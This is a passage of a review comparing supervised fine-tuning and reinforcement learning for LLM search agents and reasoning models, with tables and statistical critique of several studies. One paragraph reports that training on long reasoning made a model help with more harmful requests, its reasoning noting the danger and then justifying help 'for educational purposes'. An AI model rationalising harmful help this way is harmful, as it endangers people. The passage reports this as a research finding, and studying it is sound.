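The advantage holds only in part. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model by SFT and another by RL on the same 200 questions. When each model had 64 attempts at every test question, the RL model solved more of the questions that need two dependent searches, but only about as many of those that need two independent searches. With a single attempt, the SFT model was slightly more accurate overall.

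### Reliability and reach

Zhai and colleagues allowed so many attempts because researchers disagree about whether a model that scores higher after RL has learned to solve new problems or just solves more reliably the ones it could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, before and after RL on mathematics, code and problems with images. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the test set than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another run, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1%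 to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

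SFT on a stronger model's solutions had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL stays within the base model's abilities, while distillation can add to them. But their RL models did not interact with an environment, and they suggested that RL might go beyond the base model's abilities with interaction over several turns, which a search agent has.

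### Counting attempts and searches

Zhai and colleagues extended pass@k to agents with a measure they call PASS@(k,T). It is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct when each attempt can use at most T rounds of search. They sampled n = 64 attempts at each question for each value of T, counted the number correct, $c_T$, and calculated

$$\mathrm{PASS}@(k,T)=1-\binom{n-c_T}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

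The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the 64 are all wrong. If a model gets 3 of its 64 attempts right, PASS@(k,T) is 4.7% for k = 1, 33.5% for k = 8 and 100% for k = 64, where one correct attempt gives the same score as 64.

The limit on searches matters for questions like the one about Citibank, where the second query depends on the first result. When an agent is limited to one search per attempt, extra attempts help only if the agent recalls or guesses the missing fact.

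Zhai and colleagues call the questions that a model solves at least once its capability boundary. Their formal definition allows unlimited attempts, which would eventually let a language model solve nearly every question, because it gives some small probability to almost any answer. In practice, a question is outside the boundary if the model failed it 64 times.

### The same 200 questions

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training questions came from HotpotQA. Half were bridge questions, like the one about Citibank, where the second search depends on the result of the first. The other half were comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first, where both searches can be written from the question alone. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two with the evidence and eight distractors, and a keyword search engine returned one paragraph per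 query.

For SFT, Zhai and colleagues wrote one demonstration per question by filling in a template. HotpotQA's annotations identify the two paragraphs with the evidence, so each demonstration searches for their exact titles, one after the other, and then gives the reference answer. For RL, they used GRPO with eight rollouts per question and a reward of 1 for an exact match. Both methods used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

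The test had 100 new bridge questions and 100 new comparison questions from HotpotQA, and 100 mathematics problems. The models could search up to five times per attempt on the HotpotQA questions but had no search tool for the mathematics problems. The table shows percentage accuracy on a single attempt and the number of questions solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Test questions | Base, 1 attempt | SFT, 1 attempt | RL, 1 attempt | Base, 64 attempts | SFT, 64 attempts | RL, 64 attempts |
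|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 36.3 | 27.4 | 33.5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Comparison | 18.6 | 39.8 | 27.8 | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Mathematics | 42.5 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 84 | 89 | 84 |

On bridge questions, the RL model solved nine that the SFT model did not, and the SFT model solved one that the RL model did not. Compared with the base model, the RL model gained five questions and lost one, while the SFT model gained three and lost seven. The RL model was slightly worse than the base model with one attempt per question and overtook it at about four attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics, where the RL model led with few attempts and the base model overtook it with more. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do and SFT reduced it. They attribute the difference to the learning signal because both methods trained on the same questions.

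The ranking changes on single-attempt scores, where SFT averaged about 34% across the two question types, RL 31% and the base model 27%. SFT led RL by 12 points on comparison questions and trailed by 6 on bridge questions. The claims for Search-R1 and R1-Searcher rest on single-attempt accuracy, and RL had no overall advantage on that measure here. SFT also did not damage the model's mathematics, although its losses in the card game might have suggested it would.

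The RL run may have been weak. Search-R1 and R1-Searcher had large gains in single-attempt accuracy, whereas this run lowered it on bridge questions. Zhai and colleagues had only 200 training questions and used two per update, and the average reward did not rise steadily after the fifth of ten passes. With more questions or larger batches, RL might have done better on a single attempt.

### How firm is the lead?

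An exact paired test uses only the questions on which two models differ. RL and SFT differed on ten bridge questions, and RL did better on nine of them. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). The evidence that RL improved on the base model is much weaker, with five gains and one loss (p ≈ 0.22). Adding the comparison questions, where RL also gained five and lost one, gives ten gains and two losses (p ≈ 0.04). SFT gained three and lost seven (p ≈ 0.34), so its decline below the base model could easily be chance. These tests account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs, and each method had only one full run.

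Zhai and colleagues instead used a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the 64 attempts at each question, with each attempt succeeding at the observed rate. They say RL's gains over the base model on bridge questions are well above SFT's, but the 95% intervals are almost the same, 2 to 8 questions for RL and 2 to 7 for SFT.

Some of the successes would probably not recur if the same model were tested again. In the bootstrap, the simulated RL model solved 77.2 bridge questions on average, compared with 81 in the experiment. A question that the model solved once in 64 attempts has more than a one-in-three chance of going unsolved in the next 64. The simulation can lose such questions but can't gain any, because it assigns a success rate of zero to questions with no successes. In a real repetition, the same model would probably lose about four questions and gain about as many, so five gains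 over the base model are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The lead over SFT also depends on how many searches each attempt can use. The table shows how many of the 100 bridge questions each model solved in 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues generated new attempts for each search limit.

| Searches allowed per attempt | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
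| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

RL was ahead at every search limit, which makes it more likely that the lead is real. But with three searches, enough for a question that needs two, RL led SFT by only three questions and the base model by two. The size of the lead also changed late in training. With up to five searches, RL solved 78 questions at step 850 and 81 at the final checkpoint, step 1,000.

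Some of the solved questions were probably guesses. Without searching, SFT solved 67 of the comparison questions at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 24 for RL and 6 for the base model. A question about which of two people was born first has only two likely answers, so a model that names one of them on every attempt will usually be right at least once. The near tie on comparison questions (86 against 85) is therefore poor evidence that the two models search equally well. But guessing can't explain RL's lead on bridge questions, because SFT also guessed more successfully there, solving 20 without searching, compared with RL's 9.

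### What was not equal

Although both methods trained on the same questions, RL got more practice. It generated 16,000 rollouts (200 questions, eight rollouts each, ten passes), while SFT made three passes over 200 demonstrations. RL took about 55 hours on one graphics processor and SFT about 12 minutes.

The trajectories also came from different sources. RL learned from the model's own attempts, including failed searches. The SFT demonstrations came from a template, and every search found the right paragraph, so the model saw no example of what to do when a search fails. Some queries may also have been impossible to work out from the question, because they used the exact titles from the annotations. The comparison therefore shows that RL with 16,000 attempts beat SFT with 200 template demonstrations on bridge questions. It doesn't "isolate" exploration as the cause, as Zhai and colleagues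 claim it does, because SFT on a large number of the model's own successful attempts might have done as well.

Yue and colleagues tested a distilled model that had learned by SFT from DeepSeek-R1's detailed solutions. It solved more problems than its base model even with many attempts, which is another reason to doubt that imitation itself was the problem. Experiments that equalise the number of attempts or improve the demonstrations can test this more directly.

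The study also provides little evidence about generalisation to new kinds of data. The test questions were new, but they came from HotpotQA, like the training questions, and were answered using the same search tool over ten paragraphs. All the search scores are therefore in-domain in the sense used so far.

### What changed in the models

Zhai and colleagues analysed attempts at the bridge questions to look for the source of RL's lead. They counted the different query sequences each model produced in 64 attempts at a question. They also measured how well the base model predicted the trained models' successful attempts, treating the queries separately from the reasoning and answers. They report this as perplexity, converted below to the typical probability the base model gave each token.

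| Measure | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different query sequences per question | 40.1 | 14.7 | 45.5 |
| Sequences that the base model never produced | – | 97.7% | 83.9% |
| Base model's typical probability for a query token | – | 37% | 48% |
| Base model's typical probability for a reasoning or answer token | – | 25% | 32% |

SFT replaced the base model's varied searches with a few new ones. This probably hurts when a model has 64 attempts, because many of them repeat the same mistake. It matters less with a single attempt, and the new searches evidently worked well on comparison questions.

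Zhai and colleagues found that RL kept the variety across separate attempts. Similarly, *KARL* (2026) reports that after RL a larger agent found more distinct documents over successive searches within a single attempt, although it was not explicitly rewarded for this.

RL probably moved the model less than the 83.9% figure suggests. The base model produced about 40 different sequences in 64 attempts, so another 64 attempts by the same model would also include many sequences that were not in the first 64.

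Zhai and colleagues also infer that RL mainly changed how the model reasons about search results, because the base model predicted the RL model's reasoning less accurately than its queries. But the same was true of the SFT model, by nearly the same ratio. Queries often repeat names from the question or the last result, which may make them easier to predict in any model's output. The analysis doesn't include how well the base model predicts its own attempts, which would show whether a similar gap exists without either kind of training.

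Zhai and colleagues tried to separate searching from reasoning by swapping searches between the models. They took the queries and results from each model's first successful attempt at a question, removed the reasoning, and had each model write an answer from them. With the base model's searches, the base model answered 10 of 77 questions correctly and the RL model 11. With the RL model's searches, both answered 12 of 81 correctly. If anything, the searches seem to matter slightly more than the reasoning, but the differences are well within noise. The scores are also strangely low, given that all of these searches came from attempts that had ended in a correct answer. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the different prompt, so the test may be a poor guide to how the agents normally work.

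Reasoning and searching are hard to separate on bridge questions. On the five bridge questions that the RL model solved and the base model did not, the base model's first search usually worked, but it then reworded the first question, wrote an overly specific query, or picked the wrong name from the retrieved paragraph. The RL model tended to copy the right name into its next query, so reading the paragraph better also improved its search.

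### Did RL add a new ability?

Zhai and colleagues describe the change as reweighting, meaning that RL made some of the base model's existing strategies more likely but added few new ones. Yue and colleagues would largely agree. On this view, the base model could already solve the extra bridge questions, but too rarely for 64 attempts to show it. The remaining dispute is whether RL brings more of these rare successes within reach than it puts out of reach. It put more out of reach in the mathematics experiments. It may have brought more within reach on bridge questions, but the evidence is limited.

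Later work on mathematics is divided. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, while a growing number of other problems stopped being solved, so a fall in the total number solved can hide real gains. Some of these changes would occur without training, because the base model would also solve a few of the problems it had missed if given another 256 attempts. A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing the total solved. When the updates came only from problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

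Two studies looked inside the models instead. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had almost no measurable link to reasoning early in RL and a clear one by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviours. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of the model's processing. Neither study measured whether a search agent can answer more questions.

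### MMSearch-R1: a shared pool of questions

Two other projects compared SFT and RL on questions from the same source, with less control over which questions each method used. In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues started with a pool of 13,200 questions about images. For SFT, they had GPT-4o answer all of them with the same instructions and search tools, then kept the 8,000 trajectories that ended in a correct answer. For RL, they used the balanced set of 5,000 questions described earlier, from the same pool.

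RL scored higher on all five test sets, including three that supplied no training questions. Wu, Deng and colleagues conclude that RL uses data more efficiently, since it needed fewer questions. But RL used many more trajectories. It trained for 50 steps with 512 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, or about 200,000 attempts, while SFT made one pass over 8,000 trajectories.

Both methods started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and left search results out of the loss. But Wu, Deng and colleagues balanced the RL questions and removed those that an earlier RL-trained model had failed in all eight attempts. They did neither for SFT, so better-chosen questions may explain part of the result.

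GPT-4o may also have been a poor teacher of when to search. It could choose whether to use the tools, and without searching it averaged 36.0% on the five test sets, compared with 21.9% for the 7-billion-parameter student. A demonstration in which GPT-4o correctly answers from memory teaches the student to skip a search that the student may need. RL instead rewards the student according to what the student itself can answer. Consistent with this, the RL model searched more often than the model trained on demonstrations on MMSearch and LiveVQA, whose questions depend on recent or rare facts.

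### MemSearcher: a teacher new to the task

In *MemSearcher*, Yuan, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that chooses each step using only the question and a short set of notes, which it rewrites after each search, instead of its full history. Both RL and SFT started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For RL, they used GRPO on Search-R1's training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For SFT, they gave questions from the same data to the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained on its trajectories that ended in a correct answer.

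RL averaged 43.8% exact match over the seven test sets, and SFT averaged 28.5%. The next table separates the results on the two training datasets from those on the five new ones.

| Model | Two training datasets | Five new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.2 | 14.4 |
| SFT | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| RL | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| RL's lead over SFT | 20.9 | 13.0 |

RL was much more accurate on both groups of datasets, but its lead was smaller on the new ones, as in R1-Searcher's comparison. SFT gained 10.4 points on the datasets it had trained on and 15.6 on the new ones, so there is no sign that it had merely memorised its examples. Much of that difference comes from Bamboogle, where SFT beat RL by 46.4% to 42.4%, or 58 correct answers to 53. Without Bamboogle, SFT gained about the same on both groups, and RL led by 17.3 points on the new datasets, still less than on the training datasets.

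Yuan and colleagues don't report how many trajectories SFT used, so we can't compare how much training each method received. One pass over Search-R1's roughly 170,000 questions with five rollouts each would give RL about 850,000 attempts. Keeping only the teacher's correct trajectories also removed the questions the teacher failed on from the SFT data, and those were probably harder.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the teacher too, since nobody had trained it to keep this kind of notes. They did not report the teacher's score, but the untrained 14-billion-parameter model averaged only 27.7% with the same system, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model after SFT. Filtering by the final answer doesn't remove every faulty step either. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *VGR-Searcher* that a trajectory with a correct answer can still contain faulty tool calls, which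 SFT then teaches the student to copy.

Zhai and colleagues found RL's advantage concentrated on questions with dependent searches, but Yuan and colleagues did not. Their largest lead for RL over SFT was 29.7 points on TriviaQA, which is not a multi-hop dataset. On MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset, RL led by only 4.0 points, although both models scored below 20% there. As in R1-Searcher's comparison, part of the TriviaQA gap may come from the wording of the answers, because Yuan and colleagues used F1 as the RL reward and scored both models only by exact match.

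## Can better demonstrations close the gap?

Better demonstrations can close the gap on puzzles and mathematics. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 found that SFT could match or beat RL once it had better examples, more of them, or more time to learn from them. But none of the three trained a search agent, and in two of them the best examples came from a model already trained with RL. In search, the agent OffSeeker learned only from stored examples and performed almost as well as an agent of similar size that had trained by searching the live web, but the two learned from different data.

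### A prompt that never changes

In Chu and colleagues' card game, SFT failed when the face cards changed value. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the training prompts caused this failure, because every prompt stated the same rule and the model could learn to play without reading it.

They tested this idea on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid and cannot pull them. The Sokoban examples used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with these commands. When the prompt renamed them, for instance to the numbers 1 to 4, the model solved none.

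Lin and colleagues then built a version in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. A model that followed its instructions would score nothing, but Qwen scored 93%. It could still play, but it was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied. In the equivalent test on the card game, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68% but Qwen scored only 1%, so this explanation does not account for Qwen's poor results with new card values.

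Lin and colleagues varied the prompts in the examples, using random words for the Sokoban commands and several values for the face cards. They also replaced bare answers with worked reasoning that led to the answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO after a short round of SFT. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

| Training | Cards: face cards worth 10, as in training | Cards: all worth 5 | Cards: worth 11, 12 and 13 | Sokoban: original commands | Sokoban: numbers as commands | Sokoban: larger grid, two boxes |
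|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 | 23 | 6 | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, answers, varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 7 | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT, reasoning | 95 | 90 | 86 | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 96 | 93 | 89 | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| RL | 93 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varied prompts nearly solved the problem of renamed commands but hardly helped when the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, the test Chu and colleagues had used. Demonstrations with worked reasoning raised the score on that test from 6% to 86%, even with a fixed prompt. Numbers above 10 never appeared in training, and a model can probably handle unfamiliar numbers more easily if it writes out the arithmetic. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), lists several other studies in which SFT without written reasoning generalised poorly, though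 it also cites evidence that reasoning can be too long.

The evidence that SFT with reasoning and varied prompts beats RL is weaker than the evidence that it beats ordinary SFT. In Sokoban, RL was rewarded for matching each of an expert's moves rather than for solving the whole puzzle, and with Llama it solved only 43% of the kind of puzzle it had trained on. The card game is a better comparison, because RL reached over 90% with both models under the training rule. SFT with reasoning and varied prompts led on most of the changed versions of the game, but with Llama, RL did better on five-card hands, at 37% against 23%.

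The reasoning examples also depended partly on RL. Lin and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, by RL on each task, then sampled 16 of its attempts at each problem and kept the correct ones.

### Training length, data quality and model strength

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, asked when training on mathematics improves other kinds of reasoning. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B, including its false starts and checks. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had improved little on other tasks and got worse at some, as earlier studies had found.

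They then trained the model for eight passes, or 640 steps, and tested it along the way. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Training step | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | LiveCodeBench accuracy | Average length of a GPQA-Diamond response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8% | 37.5% | 1,000 tokens |
| 20 | 28.3% | 14.8% | 23,100 tokens |
| 80 (end of first pass) | 49.0% | 43.3% | 16,400 tokens |
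| 640 | 63.3% | 55.1% | 9,000 tokens |

At step 20, SFT appeared to have damaged the model's other abilities. The model had learned to write at great length but not to reason well. Its answers later became shorter and more accurate. Training can also go on too long. With 16 passes and a high learning rate that never fell, scores dropped on most tests, including mathematics.

The quality of the solutions mattered just as much. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the same problems with human-written solutions, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training instead on only the final summaries of Qwen3-32B's solutions raised the score to 40.3%, and training on the full reasoning raised it to 55.1%.

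Training on a narrow task can improve a model's performance on other tasks. Countdown is an arithmetic game, much like Chu and colleagues' card game, in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Training on long solutions to Countdown raised Qwen3-14B's score on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its LiveCodeBench score to 43.8%. These solutions contain little mathematical knowledge, but they show a model trying an approach, checking it and backtracking.

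Weaker models gained less from the same data. Training on the mathematics solutions raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's GPQA-Diamond score from 14.6% to 37.9%, but lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.3% to 9.4%. Size was not the only factor, since InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that started with weaker reasoning, gained almost nothing in mathematics from training on Countdown.

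Training on long reasoning also made the model less safe. Ren and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. The share that received the worst rating rose from 20.0% to 53.7% after training on full solutions, but only to 23.3% after training on the summaries. The model's reasoning often identified the danger but then justified helping, for example "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues do not report this test for an RL-trained model, so learning to reason at length may reduce safety whatever the training method.

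Ren and colleagues did compare SFT with GRPO in other respects, using the same base model, questions and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including 66.0% against 19.7% on AIME 2024 and 63.3% against 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond. Results for instruction-following and truthfulness were mixed. SFT learned from a larger model's solutions, while GRPO had only those the 14-billion-parameter model could find by itself. The comparison also did not match total computation, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that SFT is better in general.

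### Matching the number of attempts

In the search comparisons so far, RL trained on far more trajectories than SFT. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in a mathematics experiment in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 problems with eight attempts at each, or about 138,000 attempts, of which about 39,600 were correct. They then built SFT datasets of several sizes to match different parts of this total.

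Some solutions came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and others from the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. Hou and colleagues tested the models on 12 sets of questions outside mathematics, including science exams, planning problems and flight bookings with complicated conditions. RL raised the average score on mathematics from 42.7% to 50.9%, and the average on the other tests from 33.8% to 43.8%.

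| Training | Solutions used for SFT | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct solution per problem, Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct solution per problem, RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, one correct solution per problem, 70% RL-trained model and 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, all attempts matched, Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
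| SFT, all attempts matched, RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, all attempts matched, 90% RL-trained model and 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

With one solution per problem, SFT did as well as RL on mathematics but worse on other tests. When Hou and colleagues matched the number of correct attempts, about 39,600, SFT came close to RL on those tests. Adding about 98,600 wrong attempts closed the rest of the gap.

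Wrong solutions may help because a long solution can be mostly sound and still end in a wrong answer. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade the reasoning in samples of the wrong attempts. The models rated it correct or mostly correct up to the final answer in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong attempts with new correct ones made little difference, giving an average of 43.4% against 43.7%.

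The best SFT model leads RL by only 0.6 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and Hou and colleagues trained each model once, so this is a tie. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6% against 42.5% for RL.

### More solutions or more passes?

A larger dataset also means more training. To separate the two effects, Hou and colleagues trained a model on the 39,600 correct solutions three times, which took roughly as much computation as one pass through all 138,000 attempts. This model did worse outside mathematics than the one trained on the larger set, so new solutions were more useful than repeated ones.

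Ren and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, training eight times on 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while training once on 20,000 gave 46.8%. The type of solution may explain the disagreement. Ren and colleagues used very long solutions written by a different model, which a base model may need to see several times before it can imitate them well. Hou and colleagues' best data came mostly from a model closely related to the one they were training.

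Hou and colleagues argue that larger datasets help because they include rare methods of solving problems. They used a language model to label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138. The RL-trained model's solutions covered 101 of these with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. A model trained on a dataset without the rare methods used them less in the tests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it used them in 40 correct responses, compared with 108 for the model trained on the full set. This is a small effect if the counts cover the whole test, which has about 12,000 questions, so rare methods probably explain only part of the improvement.

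They also prove a version of the argument for a very simple language model with one attention layer. Each training problem has $K$ correct solutions, one common and the others rare, and each test problem can be solved in only one of these ways. After SFT, the model almost always succeeds if the required method makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training solutions to that problem, and succeeds at most half the time if it makes up no more than $1/K$. After RL, it succeeds with every method. But the proof assumes that RL can calculate the expected reward exactly, as if it had already tried every solution, whereas real RL has to find a rare solution before it can reinforce it.

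### How much of the gap was answer format?

When SFT uses one solution per problem from the RL-trained model, nearly three-quarters of RL's lead over it comes from two of the 12 tests, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing should score about 10%. SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. Poor reasoning alone is unlikely to produce such a low score, so the scoring program probably found no usable answer in most of the model's responses. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% here but 34.8% in Ren and colleagues' tests, which used a different prompt.

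The gap is much smaller on the other ten tests, where the averages for the models trained on one solution per problem are as follows.

| Training | Average on the ten other tests |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5 |
| RL | 44.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 44.5 |

On these tests, SFT on a good mixture of about 15,000 solutions matched RL. Part of the gain from larger datasets may have come from learning to give the final answer more reliably. The same kind of learning accounted for part of Search-R1's exact-match score.

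### What SFT inherited from RL

More solutions alone did not close the gap. SFT on about 138,000 attempts from Qwen3-14B reached 36.7%, seven points below SFT on the same number of attempts from the RL-trained model. In the main experiment, the mixture that tied with RL took nine-tenths of its data from a model already trained with RL on the same problems, so SFT was copying better methods that RL had found.

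This also means that the matched total counts only the attempts SFT trained on. Producing them required completing the RL run and then generating new attempts with the RL-trained model. Hou and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts per problem for the datasets with one correct solution per problem. SFT on this data therefore can't replace the initial RL run.

The result still counts against Chu and colleagues' claim that memorisation is part of "the fundamental nature of SFT". With the same loss and base model, the average ranged from 34.9% to 44.4% depending on the training data. Much of RL's advantage in this experiment came from the solutions it generated, and a fresh copy of the model could gain that advantage through SFT on those solutions.

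A stricter test would use only correct attempts that the model produced before RL. Search-R1's rejection-sampling baseline is closer to this, but it probably trained on far fewer attempts than RL did.

### Which lessons apply to search?

The case for including reasoning in the examples applies best to search, because Search-R1's SFT baseline probably learned to answer without reasoning. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained this way would generalise poorly even if SFT had no other disadvantage.

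The number of trajectories should matter in search too. In mathematics, a roughly ninefold imbalance was enough to make RL look clearly better, and the imbalance was larger for R1-Searcher and in Zhai and colleagues' experiment. But the amount of data that closed the gap in mathematics can't be used to estimate how much a search agent would need.

Varied prompts should help when a search agent has to handle new instructions, tags or tool names. But a lack of varied prompts can't explain why SFT trails RL on an ordinary new dataset, where the instructions and tools are the same as in training.

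Ren and colleagues' early dip is a weaker guide, because it came with a sudden jump in response length as base models learned to write solutions of thousands of tokens. Zhai and colleagues' demonstrations contained only two searches and an answer, so longer training might not have improved their SFT model in the same way. Ren and colleagues' finding about model strength is more relevant, because many search agents have only 3 to 8 billion parameters and might learn the style of a long demonstration without the skill.

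Training on wrong attempts is riskier in search than in mathematics, because a search agent often goes wrong early, while a mathematical solution can be sound until a late slip. If the agent decides that George III was the last Hanoverian king, every later query is about the wrong person, and SFT would teach the model to continue in the same way. Some failed attempts could still be useful, for instance if they show an agent rewording a query that found nothing.

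Search also differs from these tasks because part of each trajectory comes from outside the model. A mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, and a Sokoban player can see the whole board. If a search agent words a query slightly differently from its teacher, it may get different passages and have to continue from a point that no demonstration covered.

### A search agent trained offline

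Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, tested how well an agent trained on stored data could perform on the live web. They generated 66,000 difficult questions by following links between obscure people, places and organisations. On a sample of these, the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 needed an average of 11.2 tool calls per question. They had commercial models attempt the questions with live search and removed attempts with errors or wrong answers. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 33,000 trajectories, made up of the remaining attempts and a small number from other tasks.

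The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The SFT model made several attempts at each question, and another model scored them for accuracy, logic and overall quality. Zhou and colleagues paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering. DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(T^+)-\Delta(T^-)]\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta(T)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(T)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(T)}$$

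where $T^+$ is the better trajectory, $T^-$ is the worse one, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better trajectory gains probability relative to the worse one.

OffSeeker therefore learned from its own attempts, including bad ones. It made them all before DPO began, whereas an agent trained by online RL keeps making new attempts as it improves.

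Zhou and colleagues compared it with WebExplorer-8B, which was trained with SFT and then online RL. They tested both agents themselves. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has very hard questions from many academic fields, and WebWalkerQA has questions that require following links through websites.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer-8B, SFT and online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
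| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| GAIA (text only) | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| HLE (text only) | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

WebExplorer scored higher on the three benchmarks that require the most persistent searching, and OffSeeker scored higher on the other three. With SFT alone, OffSeeker led only on WebWalkerQA and tied on GAIA. DPO raised all six of OffSeeker's scores, by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

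Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The GAIA scores are consistent with 53 correct answers out of 103 for OffSeeker and 49 for WebExplorer. Even if OffSeeker had correctly answered every question that WebExplorer did and four more, a paired test would give p = 0.125. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe all of OffSeeker's improvements as statistically significant. In a separate test of context length, they report 56.3% for OffSeeker on GAIA and 30.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, so another run or different settings can change a score by several points.

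The comparison also does not isolate the effect of online RL. WebExplorer used about 13,000 trajectories for SFT, while OffSeeker used 33,000, and each project wrote its own questions. More or better demonstrations could have made up for OffSeeker's lack of online RL, or WebExplorer's questions could have been better practice for BrowseComp. A controlled test would start from OffSeeker's SFT model and train one copy with DPO and another with online RL on the same questions. Zhou and colleagues did run GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, but they did so to measure its cost and do not report the resulting model's scores on the six benchmarks.

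That run lasted 50 steps of 20 to 30 minutes each and cost about $350 in web search fees. Zhou and colleagues estimated the fees for other projects from published training details, assuming 15 searches per attempt at $1 per thousand searches. Their estimates were at least $2,918 for WebExplorer's RL and at least $4,300 for that of another agent, DeepDive.

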